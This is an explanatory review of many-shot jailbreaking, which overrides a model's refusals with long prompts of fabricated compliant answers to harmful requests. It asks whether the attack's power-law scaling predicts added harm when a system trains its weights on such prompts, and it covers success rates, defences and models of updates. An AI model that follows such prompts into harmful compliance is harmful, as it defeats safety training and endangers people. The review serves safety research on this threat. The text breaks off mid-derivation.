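# Does many-shot jailbreaking predict the harm from training a language model on its own context?

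## Examples in a prompt and weight updates at inference

Many-shot jailbreaking is a way to get harmful answers from a language model trained to refuse harmful requests. The attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with such requests and puts a new request at the end. The model complies more often as the number of examples grows, and a power law describes the increase. The prompt does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output.

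Some newer systems do change their weights on the text they process. In test-time training, the system treats the prompt as a small training set and adjusts the model before or while it answers. Researchers use it because long prompts take a lot of compute to process and models often use them badly, whereas a model that has trained on a document can store some of it in its weights. But training on a prompt full of bad examples might make the harm worse, and it is unclear whether the known many-shot jailbreaking curve would predict by how much.

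### Prediction, refusal and examples

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers first train it only on this task, called next-token prediction. The training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. It calculates the adjustment from the gradient, which measures how fast the error changes as each weight changes. To write an answer, the model draws a token from its predictions, adds it to the text and predicts again.

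A model with only this training will continue any text, including dangerous text. Developers therefore train it further, on human judgments of its answers or on written principles, until it behaves like a helpful assistant and refuses harmful requests. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, point out that this safety training is stored in the weights, and that guardrails built for fixed weights may not hold once a system changes its weights during use.

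In-context learning leaves the weights alone. A model sees a few worked examples in its prompt and changes its behaviour to match. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, write this as sampling an answer from

LM( · | x₁, y₁, …, x_k, y_k, x_(k+1))

where each pair (x, y) is an example and x_(k+1) is the new input. Each pair is one shot. The examples have an effect because the network's attention layers let every token draw on the tokens before it. In many-shot jailbreaking the x's are harmful requests and the y's are compliant answers, sometimes hundreds of them.

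*Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024) distinguishes learning from context, which changes the input, from learning in the weights, which changes the model. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length, while the computation needed to train on the text grows only in proportion to its length, so training starts to look attractive when inputs get very long.

### Measuring compliance

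The usual measure of a jailbreak is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) test 100 harmful requests, have another language model grade each answer from 1 to 10, and count a grade of 7 or more as harmful. They report one rate for a single answer per request, with the model always choosing its most probable next token, and a best-of-ten rate, which counts a request as a success if any of ten sampled answers is harmful.

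A model's best-of-ten compliance rate can be much higher than its single-try rate. If a model had a 4.7% chance of complying with each request, independently on each try, its best-of-ten rate would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or about 38%. Real gaps are smaller than this because compliance varies between requests, and a model will refuse some of them on every try.

A success rate can also miss changes at the low end. A model can become much more likely to comply before any sampled answer does, so researchers often look at the probabilities directly. The negative log-likelihood of a text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, measured in nats. A text with probability 1 scores 0, one with probability one half scores 0.69, and one with probability 4.7% scores 3.05. For an answer many tokens long, the scores of the tokens add up. Next-token training lowers this same quantity,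 so it can be used both to measure the effect of examples in a prompt and to drive the updates of a system that trains on them.

Log-odds are the other useful scale. If a model complies with probability p, its log-odds of complying are log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, −3 at 4.7% and +3 at 95.3%. Moving from −6 to −5 raises compliance from 0.25% to 0.67%, a change that a test with 100 requests would probably miss. Moving from −1 to 0 raises it from 27% to 50%. Two interventions that shift the log-odds equally can therefore change the compliance rate by very different amounts, depending on where the model started.

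### Training on the prompt, step by step

Take a prompt of T tokens and cut it into batches of b tokens each. The model processes the first batch with its original weights, W₀, and predicts the next token at every position. The prompt already contains those tokens, so the system can score the predictions without any human label. It computes the loss at each position (the negative log-likelihood of the token that came next), averages the gradients over the batch, and moves the weights one step in the direction that lowers the loss. It processes the second batch with the new weights, W₁, takes another step, and carries on to the end. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, write the rule as

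W_i = W_(i−1) − η · (1/b) · Σ ∇ℓ_t(W_(i−1)), summing over the tokens t in batch i

where ℓ_t is the loss at token t, ∇ℓ_t is its gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After T/b steps the model answers with whatever weights it has reached.

A toy case shows why weight updates at inference amount to memory. Tandon and colleagues remove all the attention layers from a small model, so it predicts each token from only the one before it. Once the model takes gradient steps on the text, its weights retain traces of earlier tokens, which improve later predictions.

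In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) use "reading" to mean processing text without changing the weights, and "writing" to mean keeping the update that the text produces. For many-shot jailbreaking, the comparison that matters is between a model that reads and writes a prompt and a frozen copy of that model that only reads it.

### Adapters trained on text the model still sees

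The least invasive way to train an existing chat model during use is to keep its main weights fixed and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). In *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a LoRA adapter on the user's input alone. Their method is meant for specialised fields such as medicine and agriculture, where inputs contain unfamiliar vocabulary and correct answers are not available. It updates the adapter to lower the input's perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average negative log-likelihood per token.

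It isn't obvious why learning to predict a question should change the answer. Hu and colleagues explain it with a first-order approximation. After one small step on the question x, the log-probability of an answer y becomes

log P_new(y | x) ≈ log P_old(y | x) + η · ⟨∇log P(x), ∇log P(y | x)⟩

The term in angle brackets is an inner product. It is positive when the weight changes that make the question more probable also make the answer more probable. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, the product was non-negative in 98.75% of 400 batches of question-answer pairs.

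Those were ordinary questions with their proper answers. A harmful request has two natural continuations, compliance and refusal, and both of them are on topic. If those are the only two, the log-odds of complying move by roughly

η · ⟨∇log P(x), ∇log P(comply | x) − ∇log P(refuse | x)⟩

and a measurement on ordinary questions doesn't settle the sign of that difference. Training on a harmful request could favour the harmful answer, or it could favour the refusal that safety training has attached to requests of that sort. Only experiments on harmful requests can tell.

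Adapters also vary in how long they last. Antonelli and colleagues study episodic updates, in which the system trains, answers, and then resets the weights, so an update cannot outlast its prompt. Feng and colleagues study session-persistent updates. At each turn, the model answers using its current adapter and the whole conversation so far. The system then takes a training step on the user's latest message, so each user message serves as both context and training data. The assistant's replies never enter the loss. The system keeps the updated adapter for later turns and discards it when the session ends.

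### Training on supplied requests and answers

Other systems train on examples that include the answers. Akyürek and colleagues do this for puzzles and reasoning tasks. Their system holds out one of a handful of solved examples, presents the rest as context, and trains the model to produce the held-out answer. It then repeats this with a different example held out. The system trains a temporary adapter for each task, then answers the real question with the examples still in the prompt.

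They compared three losses, which covered the held-out answer only, all the answers including those in the context, or every token including the inputs. Covering all the answers worked best, but it was only modestly better than covering the held-out answer alone (29% against 26% on a set of abstract puzzles). The form of the training data mattered more. The system solved 38% fewer puzzles when it trained on each input-answer pair without the other examples as context.

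Although the tasks were harmless, this work is relevant to jailbreaking because it compares reading examples with also training on them. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, a model that only read ten examples scored 50.5%, and one that also trained on them scored 57.8%. Training on examples can therefore add to the effect of reading them. This doesn't show that the same would happen with refusals, because the model could not yet solve these puzzles, whereas a safety-trained model can usually comply with a request it refuses.

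Replacing the solved puzzles with harmful requests and compliant answers produces something close to a many-shot prompt that is also used as a training set. Antonelli and colleagues test a version of this in which the loss covers both the requests and the supplied answers, again with a reset after each reply. The model's context contains only the new request when it answers, so the supplied pairs can affect the answer only through the weights.

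### Updates in place of distant text

End-to-End Test-Time Training, by Tandon and colleagues, uses weight updates for a different purpose, to retain information from text that the model can no longer attend to. In an ordinary Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, each new token can attend to every earlier one. Tandon and colleagues restrict attention to the most recent 8K (8,192) tokens. The compute per token then stays constant however long the text gets, but the model is poor at recalling exact details from far back.

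The model updates its weights once every 1,024 tokens. Updating after every token would be unstable and slow, since the steps could not run in parallel. The attention window must be at least as long as a batch of tokens, because the model can access those tokens only through attention until the batch is complete and the weights are updated. Luo and colleagues use the same window and step length in the models they trained to study the method.

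A Transformer is a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Tandon and colleagues update only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks, such as the last six in a model with 24. They freeze everything else because updating the attention layers destabilised training. Updating three blocks or fewer gave the model too little storage to match full attention as texts grew longer, and updating twelve worked about as well as six. Each updated block also has a second MLP that stays fixed, which protects knowledge from the original training from being overwritten. They made the MLPs narrower throughout the model so that these extra layers did not increase the total number of weights.

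Tandon and colleagues also train the initial weights, W₀, to predict well while they are being updated, whereas ordinary training looks for weights that predict well without further updates. During training, the model goes through the full procedure on each sequence as it would in use, and an outer loop then adjusts W₀ to reduce the average loss over the sequence. This is called meta-learning, and it requires gradients of gradients. In the toy model without attention, updates barely helped when they started from conventionally trained weights, but updates from meta-learned weights brought its performance close to that of a model with full attention.

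Meta-learning also complicates comparisons. Tandon and colleagues found that their model outperformed an ordinary Transformer within the first 1K tokens, before any update, when the two differed only in their starting weights. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) reports the same early advantage over the first 8K tokens. If a model of this type were easier or harder to jailbreak than an ordinary one, the starting weights, not the updates, could be the reason. A fair test would compare the same model with updates on and off.

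Suppose a many-shot prompt in such a system contains 256 shots of 200 tokens each, about 51,000 tokens in all. The model takes 50 gradient steps, each on about five shots. When it reaches the final request, roughly the last 40 shots are still inside the attention window. More than 200 have left it, and any influence they still have comes mostly through the weights. In contrast, a model with full attention and an adapter can attend to every shot, and the adapter also trains on some or all of them. The two systems could easily respond differently to the same prompt.

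The loss in End-to-End Test-Time Training covers every token, including the model's own output, so the system trains on generated tokens once they fill a batch. Luo and colleagues tested the effect over streams of 128K tokens. Keeping the updates on self-generated text, rather than reading the text and discarding them, raised the negative log-likelihood of separate human-written passages by 3.01, 6.00 and 0.40 nats per token in models of 125 million, 760 million and 3 billion parameters. Nearly all of the damage in the two smaller models disappeared when a frozen copy of the model wrote the training text. The damage came from a loop in which each update shapes the text used for the next one. The examples in a many-shot prompt are fixed in advance, so that loop can begin only with the model's own replies, and one harmful reply is probably too short to start it.

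The models that Tandon and colleagues trained have at most 3 billion parameters and no instruction or safety training, so they have not been trained to refuse requests. Predictions about jailbreaking this architecture therefore apply to a later model with safety training. The static MLP might help such a model keep its refusals, but they added it to preserve knowledge, and the model's behaviour would still depend on the layers that change.

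### Later designs keep the full context

Work in 2026 has moved towards adding weight updates to existing models without changing their attention. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) updates only the final matrix of existing MLP blocks, in chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens, and resets it at the end of each document. The model needs some further training to use the updates, but does not have to be retrained from scratch.

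Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, go further from the procedure of Tandon and colleagues than their title suggests. They start from released models with full attention and 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and train them further on long documents. At inference the model processes the prompt once. The system then computes a single change to one matrix in each selected MLP block, with no gradient passing through the whole network. The target is the hidden state, the internal vector that the same layer produces at the next position, and not the next token itself. With X for the layer's activity at each position and Y for the targets, the system finds the change ΔW that minimises

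‖Y − (W + ΔW)X‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

where λ penalises large changes. It fits this on at most the last 8,192 tokens of the prompt, writes the answer with the changed matrix, and restores the original afterwards.

In this design, the full prompt stays in the model's context, and the update supplements it for one answer. A many-shot prompt would affect the model through attention to all its shots and through one update based on the most recent ones. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a cruder update that omits the part of the calculation that evens out common and rare patterns of activity. With it, Llama-3.1-8B's average score on a set of retrieval tasks fell from 55.8 to 12.6, which they attribute to frequent or repeated patterns dominating the change. A many-shot prompt repeats one format, so how an update rule handles repetition may matter as much as how many steps it takes.

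*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) takes gradient steps on a context that the model also attends to. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) has the model pick out relevant passages, then trains on those. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) recovers the effect of token-by-token updates while computing them in chunks. A system that selects its training text might skip most of a many-shot prompt or concentrate on it, depending on which passages it selects as relevant to the final request.

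| Design | Tokens in the training loss | Text the model still attends to | How long the update lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session adapter (Feng and colleagues) | User messages | The whole conversation | Until the session ends |
| Prompt-only update (Antonelli and colleagues) | The user's prompt | The same prompt | One request |
| Supplied examples (Akyürek and colleagues) | Answers, in the best version | The examples and the new question | One task |
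| End-to-End (Tandon and colleagues) | Everything, including the model's own output | The last 8K tokens | The rest of the sequence |
| One write before answering (Ouyang and colleagues) | No token loss at inference; a fit to hidden states from up to 8,192 prompt tokens | The whole prompt | One answer |

The distinction between user text and assistant answers is less firm than the table suggests, because the attacker in a many-shot prompt can write both sides of the dialogue and send it all as one user message. A system that trains only on user messages would then train on the compliant answers too. In an ordinary conversation, where the model writes its own replies, the same system would train only on the user's requests.

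### One parameter, three steps

The effect of training directly on compliant answers is easiest to see in a model with a single adjustable number, z, the log-odds of complying. The probability of complying is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training on a compliant answer means lowering its negative log-likelihood, −log p. The derivative of that loss with respect to z is −(1 − p), so a gradient step with learning rate 1 raises z by 1 − p. Start at z = −3:

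| Steps taken | Log-odds of complying | Probability of complying | Negative log-likelihood | Size of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.00 | 4.7% | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 1 | −2.05 | 11% | 2.17 | 0.89 |
| 2 | −1.16 | 24% | 1.43 | 0.76 |
| 3 | −0.40 | 40% | 0.91 | 0.60 |

After three steps, the model goes from almost always refusing to complying two times in five. The steps are largest at the start, when the compliant answer is most surprising, and shrink as the answer becomes expected. The probability of complying still rises faster with each step here because of how log-odds convert to probabilities. In full-sized models, Hu and colleagues similarly found that inputs with high perplexity contributed more to learning than inputs the model already predicted well, and their method gives high-perplexity inputs extra weight.

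In a many-shot prompt, reading the early examples makes the later ones less surprising to the model. Suppose context alone has raised the log-odds z to +1, a 73% chance of complying. Training on the next compliant answer then raises z by only 0.27, less than a third of the first step in the table. In-context learning can reduce the surprise that drives training, so the two effects need not simply add.

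The toy model leaves out a lot. A real batch contains a thousand tokens, most of which have little to do with whether the assistant complies, so averaging over them weakens the effect on compliance. Real weights are also shared between contexts, so a change made while the examples are in the prompt may or may not carry over to a request without them. In the toy model it always carries over, because there is only one number to change. A system that trains only on requests never takes the step in the table. It can change the log-odds only indirectly, through the inner product in Hu and colleagues' approximation.

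### The question

Suppose a safety-trained model reads examples of compliance with harmful requests in its context and is also trained on them. Does it become more willing to comply than an identical model with frozen weights, does the change last after the examples are removed, and could it have been predicted from the many-shot curve? A gradient step may have the same effect as reading more examples, in which case the curve extends to cover updates. Updates may instead change how ready the model is to comply before it reads any examples, while each further example adds evidence at the same rate as before. A third possibility is that a few gradient steps undo the safety training, using far fewer examples than reading alone would need, and that the curve can't be used to predict this. Finally, training on text the model has already read may add little, and may even weaken the effect where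 imprecise traces in the weights replace examples the model could otherwise have read in full.

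## How harmful compliance grows with the number of examples in the prompt

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) measured the many-shot curve in frozen models. It reported that enough examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests could override the safety training of all five models tested: Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral 7B. It also reported that the likelihood of a harmful answer followed a simple formula as the examples accumulated. Newer models have long since overtaken all five, so the success rates are out of date. The formula is still the natural starting point for a forecast, because it gives the effect of each further example on the likelihood of a harmful answer.

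### The 2024 measurements

Anil and colleagues tested for three kinds of unwanted behaviour: helping with harmful acts, such as making weapons or spreading disinformation; answering yes-or-no personality questions in ways that show malign traits, such as psychopathy; and insulting the user in response to harmless questions. On the psychopathy questions, about 128 examples in the prompt were enough to make every model give the psychopathic answer almost every time.

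Most of the other tests used Claude 2.0. The short version of the result is that 5 shots did nothing and 256 shots worked consistently. The measured rates for harmful requests show what happened in between:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
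| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The rates had not levelled off at the longest prompts, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. But Claude 2.0 still refused between a quarter and three fifths of the requests at that length, so "consistently" overstates the result of this test. The word is more accurate for insults, which Claude 2.0 gave in more than half of its answers after about 8 shots and in more than 90% after 256. There is no single number of examples at which the effect begins, and a forecast based on one behaviour could be badly wrong about another.

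The attack's success rate also depends on the choice of requests. A separate group within the same team, using its own code, tested 128-shot prompts on Claude 2.0 with 200 behaviours from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The attack worked on 31% of them, compared with 2% for the best earlier method on the same model. In the team's own categories, the success rate at 128 shots had ranged from 29% to 64%.

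### Why researchers measure likelihood as well

Below 8 shots, almost all the rates in the table are zero. The smallest rate above zero, 0.4%, is what one harmful answer in 256 would give, so the first few examples may have had an effect that only the negative log-likelihood could detect.

Success rates also depend heavily on the grader. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored the same attacks in several ways. One family of attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when a program looked for refusal keywords and 2.7% when a language model graded the content. Repetition also had a large effect. When they drew 100 answers to each unchanged request, at least one answer succeeded for 100% of requests by keywords and 50% by the stricter grader. Measuring the likelihood a model assigns to a harmful answer requires no grader and no decision about the number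 of tries, although somebody still has to write that answer.

A single pass over a prompt with many examples is also enough to measure a whole curve: the likelihood of the first answer with no examples before it, of the second answer after one example, and so on. For a system that trains on the answers in its prompt, this curve shows the losses it would have trained on if its weights had stayed fixed.

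The likelihood of one specific written answer can be far lower than the probability that the model complies. For a yes-or-no question the two are nearly the same. For long answers, Anil and colleagues summed the negative log-likelihoods of all the tokens, and on harmful requests the totals ran from roughly 400 to 560 nats. A text at 400 nats has a probability of e⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is effectively zero, yet Claude 2.0 complied with a large share of these requests, using different wording. A compliant answer can take countless forms, and the likelihood covers only the one the researchers wrote down. On free-text answers, the curve therefore tracks the direction and relative speed of the change, but researchers have to measure separately how that change translates into compliance.

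### The power law

The formula that Anil and colleagues fitted is

−E[log P(harmful answer | n shots)] = C · n^(−α) + K

The left side is the negative log-likelihood averaged over many requests. On the right, C is the size, at one shot, of the part that more examples can remove, and the exponent α sets how quickly they remove it. Each doubling of n multiplies that part by 2^(−α), so with α = 0.3 it shrinks by about 19%. K is the part that remains however many examples the prompt contains.

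If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(negative log-likelihood) = log C − α · log n

which is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. Its slope is −α, and its height at one shot, where log n is zero, is log C. This height is the intercept. A higher intercept means a safer model at any given number of shots, because harmful answers start out less likely. If K is above zero, the line bends and flattens out as the examples accumulate.

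It's easy to read a straight line as a steady rise in harmful answers. The vertical axis is the logarithm of a quantity that is already a logarithm, and getting back to a probability means undoing both:

P = exp(−C · n^(−α))

If C = 6 and α = 0.3, and for simplicity there is only one way to comply, the probability of compliance is 0.25% with one example, 4.9% with ten, 22% with a hundred and 47% with a thousand. Each added example raises the probability by an average of about 0.5 percentage points between one and ten examples, 0.2 points between ten and a hundred, and 0.03 points between a hundred and a thousand. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of examples, the probability rises slowly at first and then quickly, although the negative log-likelihood follows a straight line on log-log axes throughout. A tester who stopped at ten examples would see the model refuse 95% of the time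 and could not tell from that rate alone how much further compliance would rise.

Averaging across requests makes the conversion from negative log-likelihood to compliance rate even less reliable. If a model complies with one request 1% of the time and another 99% of the time, its average compliance rate is 50%, but its average negative log-likelihood is 2.31, which converts to 10%. Requests that the model almost never answers dominate the average negative log-likelihood but barely affect the average compliance rate, so two models with the same curve can differ in how often they comply.

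The formula also breaks down at zero shots, where n^(−α) is infinite. People often describe the intercept as the model's behaviour without examples, and strictly speaking it isn't. Anil and colleagues tried a bounded version,

C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

which equals C + K at zero shots and behaves like the ordinary law once n is well above the constant n_c. It fitted better when there were few examples, although an extra parameter always helps a fit, and other researchers have since proposed a curve based on Bayesian inference instead. This matters more for weight updates than it did for the original work. An update can change a model before it reads a single example, and the ordinary power law has nothing to offer about that point.

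### Moving the intercept

With K = 0, the number of shots needed to bring the negative log-likelihood down to some target L is

n = (C / L)^(1/α)

Doubling C multiplies this number by 2^(1/α). With α = 0.3 that is 2^3.33, or about 10. Halving C divides it by about 10:

| Shots | C = 3 | C = 6 | C = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| 10 | 22% | 4.9% | 0.24% |
| 100 | 47% | 22% | 4.9% |
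| 1,000 | 69% | 47% | 22% |

Suppose a weight update halves C from 6 to 3 and leaves the exponent alone. Ten examples then produce the same level of risk that a hundred did before, so a prompt that was too short to be dangerous becomes long enough. If an update doubled C instead, reaching that level would take a thousand examples, which may not fit in the context. An update could therefore change the risk a great deal without changing the speed of in-context learning.

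The smaller the exponent α, the more a given cut in C reduces the number of shots needed. Halving C halves that number if α is 1, quarters it if α is 0.5, and divides it by about a thousand if α is 0.1. A 10% cut in C reduces it by 30% if α is 0.3 and by 65% if α is 0.1.

All of this assumes that K is zero, but for long answers it probably isn't, because even a model that always complied would give a low probability to any particular wording. Suppose the true curve for some long answer has a floor of 400 nats, with C = 160 and α = 0.3. The total falls from 560 nats at one shot to 446 at 64 shots. A straight line through those two points on logarithmic axes gives an exponent of about 0.05 and predicts that the total reaches 280 nats after some 300,000 shots, although the true total never falls below 400. Over the range that the researcher can measure, a steep curve above a high floor and a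 shallow curve with no floor can look much alike, but they predict very different totals beyond that range.

### What changed the parameters

On tasks unrelated to harm, such as logic problems, trivia and common-sense questions, the likelihood of the right answer followed a power law of the same form as the number of examples increased. Anil and colleagues measured this in the model that Claude 2.0 was built from, before its safety training. They take the result as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works through ordinary in-context learning. If so, removing the vulnerability could damage the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. But many processes produce power laws, so the similarity doesn't establish that the mechanism is the same.

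Anil and colleagues also worked out a toy model in which a power law arises with no change to the weights. A single attention head attends equally to all n examples and passes the average of what it reads to the final question. That average differs from its long-run value by a random error of about 1/√n. Positive and negative errors cancel in expectation, leaving an effect proportional to the squared error, or 1/n. The expected chance of success therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1. They left it to others to check whether real models contain a similar mechanism. In this account, more examples help by making the average more accurate, unlike gradient steps, each of which moves the model further.

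In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to learn faster from their prompts, with larger exponents and fewer examples needed to reach the same likelihood of a harmful answer. The difference in exponents depends partly on the formula used to fit the results, however. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, Anil and colleagues tried a law in which all sizes share one exponent and size changes only an added constant. This law fitted the results well on a test of truthfulness and a set of school mathematics problems, but failed on the psychopathy questions. Test-time training research mostly uses small models, so a forecast for a large system would have to rely on an exponent measured in smaller ones, and the exponent may change with size.

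The topic of the examples also mattered. When the final request concerned deception, examples drawn only from the discrimination category failed to elicit a harmful answer, but examples drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. For most other categories, leaving out the matching topic weakened the effect, though it still grew with the number of examples. The model seems to pick up something general about how the assistant behaves from varied examples, but only a habit confined to one subject from narrow ones. A forecast of the harm from weight updates would also have to account for how varied the examples are, since training on a narrow set might generalise more or less widely than reading it in the prompt.

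The results on safety training bear most directly on the forecast, because safety training also changes the model's weights. Anil and colleagues measured the curve during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own answers. Both methods raised the intercept without reducing the exponent. The trained model was less likely to behave harmfully at first, but adding examples was still as effective at eliciting harmful behaviour. Reinforcement learning can also make a model more or less confident in its predictions overall, but when they varied this directly, the intercept changed far less than it had during training.

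"Many-shot Jailbreaking" also tested training against the attack itself. The training prompts contained up to ten examples, often harmful ones, and always ended in a harmless answer. After about a billion tokens of this training, the intercept had risen again on test prompts with up to 30 examples, but the exponent had hardly changed. Targeted reinforcement learning on a smaller model gave the same result, and the floor K didn't change significantly in any of these experiments. Only a smaller exponent or a higher floor protects a model however many examples the prompt contains, so the paper concluded that none of the training it tested was a lasting remedy.

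A side result in "Many-shot Jailbreaking" points the other way. After enough supervised training, adding harmless examples to the prompt hardly raised the likelihood of a harmless answer, and the exponent fell towards zero, because the model had already learned what the examples showed. Training on compliant answers might likewise make harmful answers so likely without any examples that adding them would have little effect. The model would then be much more dangerous, and the exponent measured before the update would no longer describe it.

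Other text in the prompt can also reduce harmful compliance, even when the number of harmful examples stays the same. Placing a written warning before and after a 205-shot prompt cut Claude 2.0's rate of harmful answers from 61% to 2%, while adding 20 examples of refusals at the start of the prompt only cut it to 54%.

### A training method that flattened the curve

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), the first close re-examination of the claim that training leaves the exponent unchanged, contradicted it. The paper tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with prompts of up to 48 shots in a context of 8,192 tokens. Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 paper, so this was not a wholly independent replication. The power law appeared again. With the longest prompts, two language models used as judges rated 21% to 46% of the answers to harmful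 requests inappropriate, depending on the dataset, and about 97% of the answers in the insult test. With four shots, the figures were 3% to 7% for harmful requests and 42% for insults. As with Claude 2.0, insults took far fewer examples than harmful requests.

They then trained the model on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts ending in a proper refusal or a polite answer, and the rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve its other abilities. This training did change the exponent. On three of the four datasets, it became roughly zero or slightly positive, so more examples no longer made a harmful answer more likely. On the fourth, it stayed slightly negative. The rate of inappropriate answers to the longest prompts fell to 4% or less on every dataset. The trained model was as good as before at learning an unfamiliar rule from examples, so the training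 had not simply disabled in-context learning.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the change in the exponent, which was not seen in 2024, to the variety of formats in their training prompts. Without that variety, the model did not generalise beyond its training set. The studies also differed in prompt length. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts at least as long as the ones they tested, while Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten shots and tested on up to 30. A curve that is flat within the range of training lengths might begin to fall again beyond it. On the one dataset where the slope stayed negative, Ackerman and Panickssery extrapolated that failures would begin at around 256 shots, or about 32,000 tokens, four times the length they could test. It therefore remains unclear whether they removed the effect or only moved it beyond the lengths they could test. Either way, a forecaster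 can't assume that every change to the weights will shift the intercept and leave the exponent the same.

An experiment in Ackerman and Panickssery's appendix comes even closer to test-time training. In their main runs, the loss covered only the assistant's genuine reply at the end, and the harmful answers earlier in the prompt served as context. In a variant, the loss also covered the fabricated harmful answers after the first several examples, so the model trained on exactly the text an attacker would supply. This flattened the slopes very well, and the model's own answers still looked good. Ackerman and Panickssery had hoped the variant would help the model distinguish its own role from a fabricated assistant inside a user's message, but they judged it too dangerous to pursue because the model might be learning to behave badly.

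This suggests that training on compliant answers does not necessarily make a model comply. But each of those prompts ended in a refusal or a polite reply, and the loss covered that reply too, so the model could have learned that the fabricated assistant gives harmful answers while the real one gives good ones. A system that trains on an attacker's prompt during use has no such final reply to learn from.

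### Newer models

The curves come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and not all models from those years followed the pattern. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found ranges in which adding more harmful examples lowered the success rate on open Llama and Qwen models. A power law cannot produce such a dip, so a forecast for a small open model should start from measurements of that model.

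*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) tested a different attack, which uses a small number of examples in the prompt, on ten more recent OpenAI models. Its average success rate was about 14% to 15% on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, 2% to 4% on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and zero on the other six, which included GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro. The 2% to 4% averages are a little misleading, because repeated attempts eventually succeeded on three of the five harmful requests for both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. Newer models are harder to sway with a few examples, but Claude 2.0 also looked safe with 4, so a test with a few examples can't rule out more harmful compliance at a hundred.

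In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few bad answers on one subject make a model behave badly on others. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of an assistant giving reckless advice about money or about extreme sports, then asked it general questions, most of them unrelated to the examples. About 31% of its answers were misaligned. When the same advice appeared as documents to consult, the figure was below 1%. For Grok 4.1, the figure was about 11% with the financial examples. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect, but with only 32 answers per condition, the test could have missed a true rate of several per cent.

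On Gemini, the effect of the financial examples was strongest with two to eight examples and faded in longer prompts as the model refused more often. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even at 128 shots. The decline on Gemini is the reverse of the 2024 pattern, but Liu and colleagues measured how bad behaviour spreads to ordinary questions. Compliance with harmful requests may still follow the older curve, and neither 2026 study measured it over hundreds of shots. A forecaster would therefore have to check whether a power law fits current frontier models, and then measure the intercept and exponent again.

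Systems that update their weights may also lose the distinction between demonstrations and documents. Gemini's behaviour differed greatly depending on whether the prompt presented the same harmful sentences as conduct to continue or as material to read. A next-token loss covers those sentences in both cases. The surrounding text still affects the gradient, so an update might preserve the distinction, but the training objective does not require this. If an update blurred the distinction, harmful text that a frozen model can process safely as a document could begin to change behaviour, and a curve measured on demonstrations would not show the change.

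## The view that updates repeat what the context already does

Several theoretical results give a reason to expect the many-shot curve to carry over to weight updates. They suggest that a model reading examples already does something close to gradient descent on them, in its activations (the temporary numbers it computes from a text) rather than its weights. If so, the curve measured on a frozen model is a learning curve for gradient descent on compliant answers, and a system that takes real gradient steps on those answers should move along the same curve.

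The exact results linking in-context learning to training updates concern very small models or purely algebraic identities, and most tests on real language models have found only a loose resemblance between the two.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

The basic result, from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022), is about linear regression, in which a model predicts a number y by multiplying a list of numbers x by a list of weights w. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives the shortest version, which starts with all the weights at zero.

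Take n examples (x_i, y_i) and let the loss be half the total squared error, ½ Σ (w · x_i − y_i)². At w = 0 the gradient is −Σ y_i x_i, so one step with learning rate η gives

w₁ = η Σ y_i x_i

and the prediction for a new input x is

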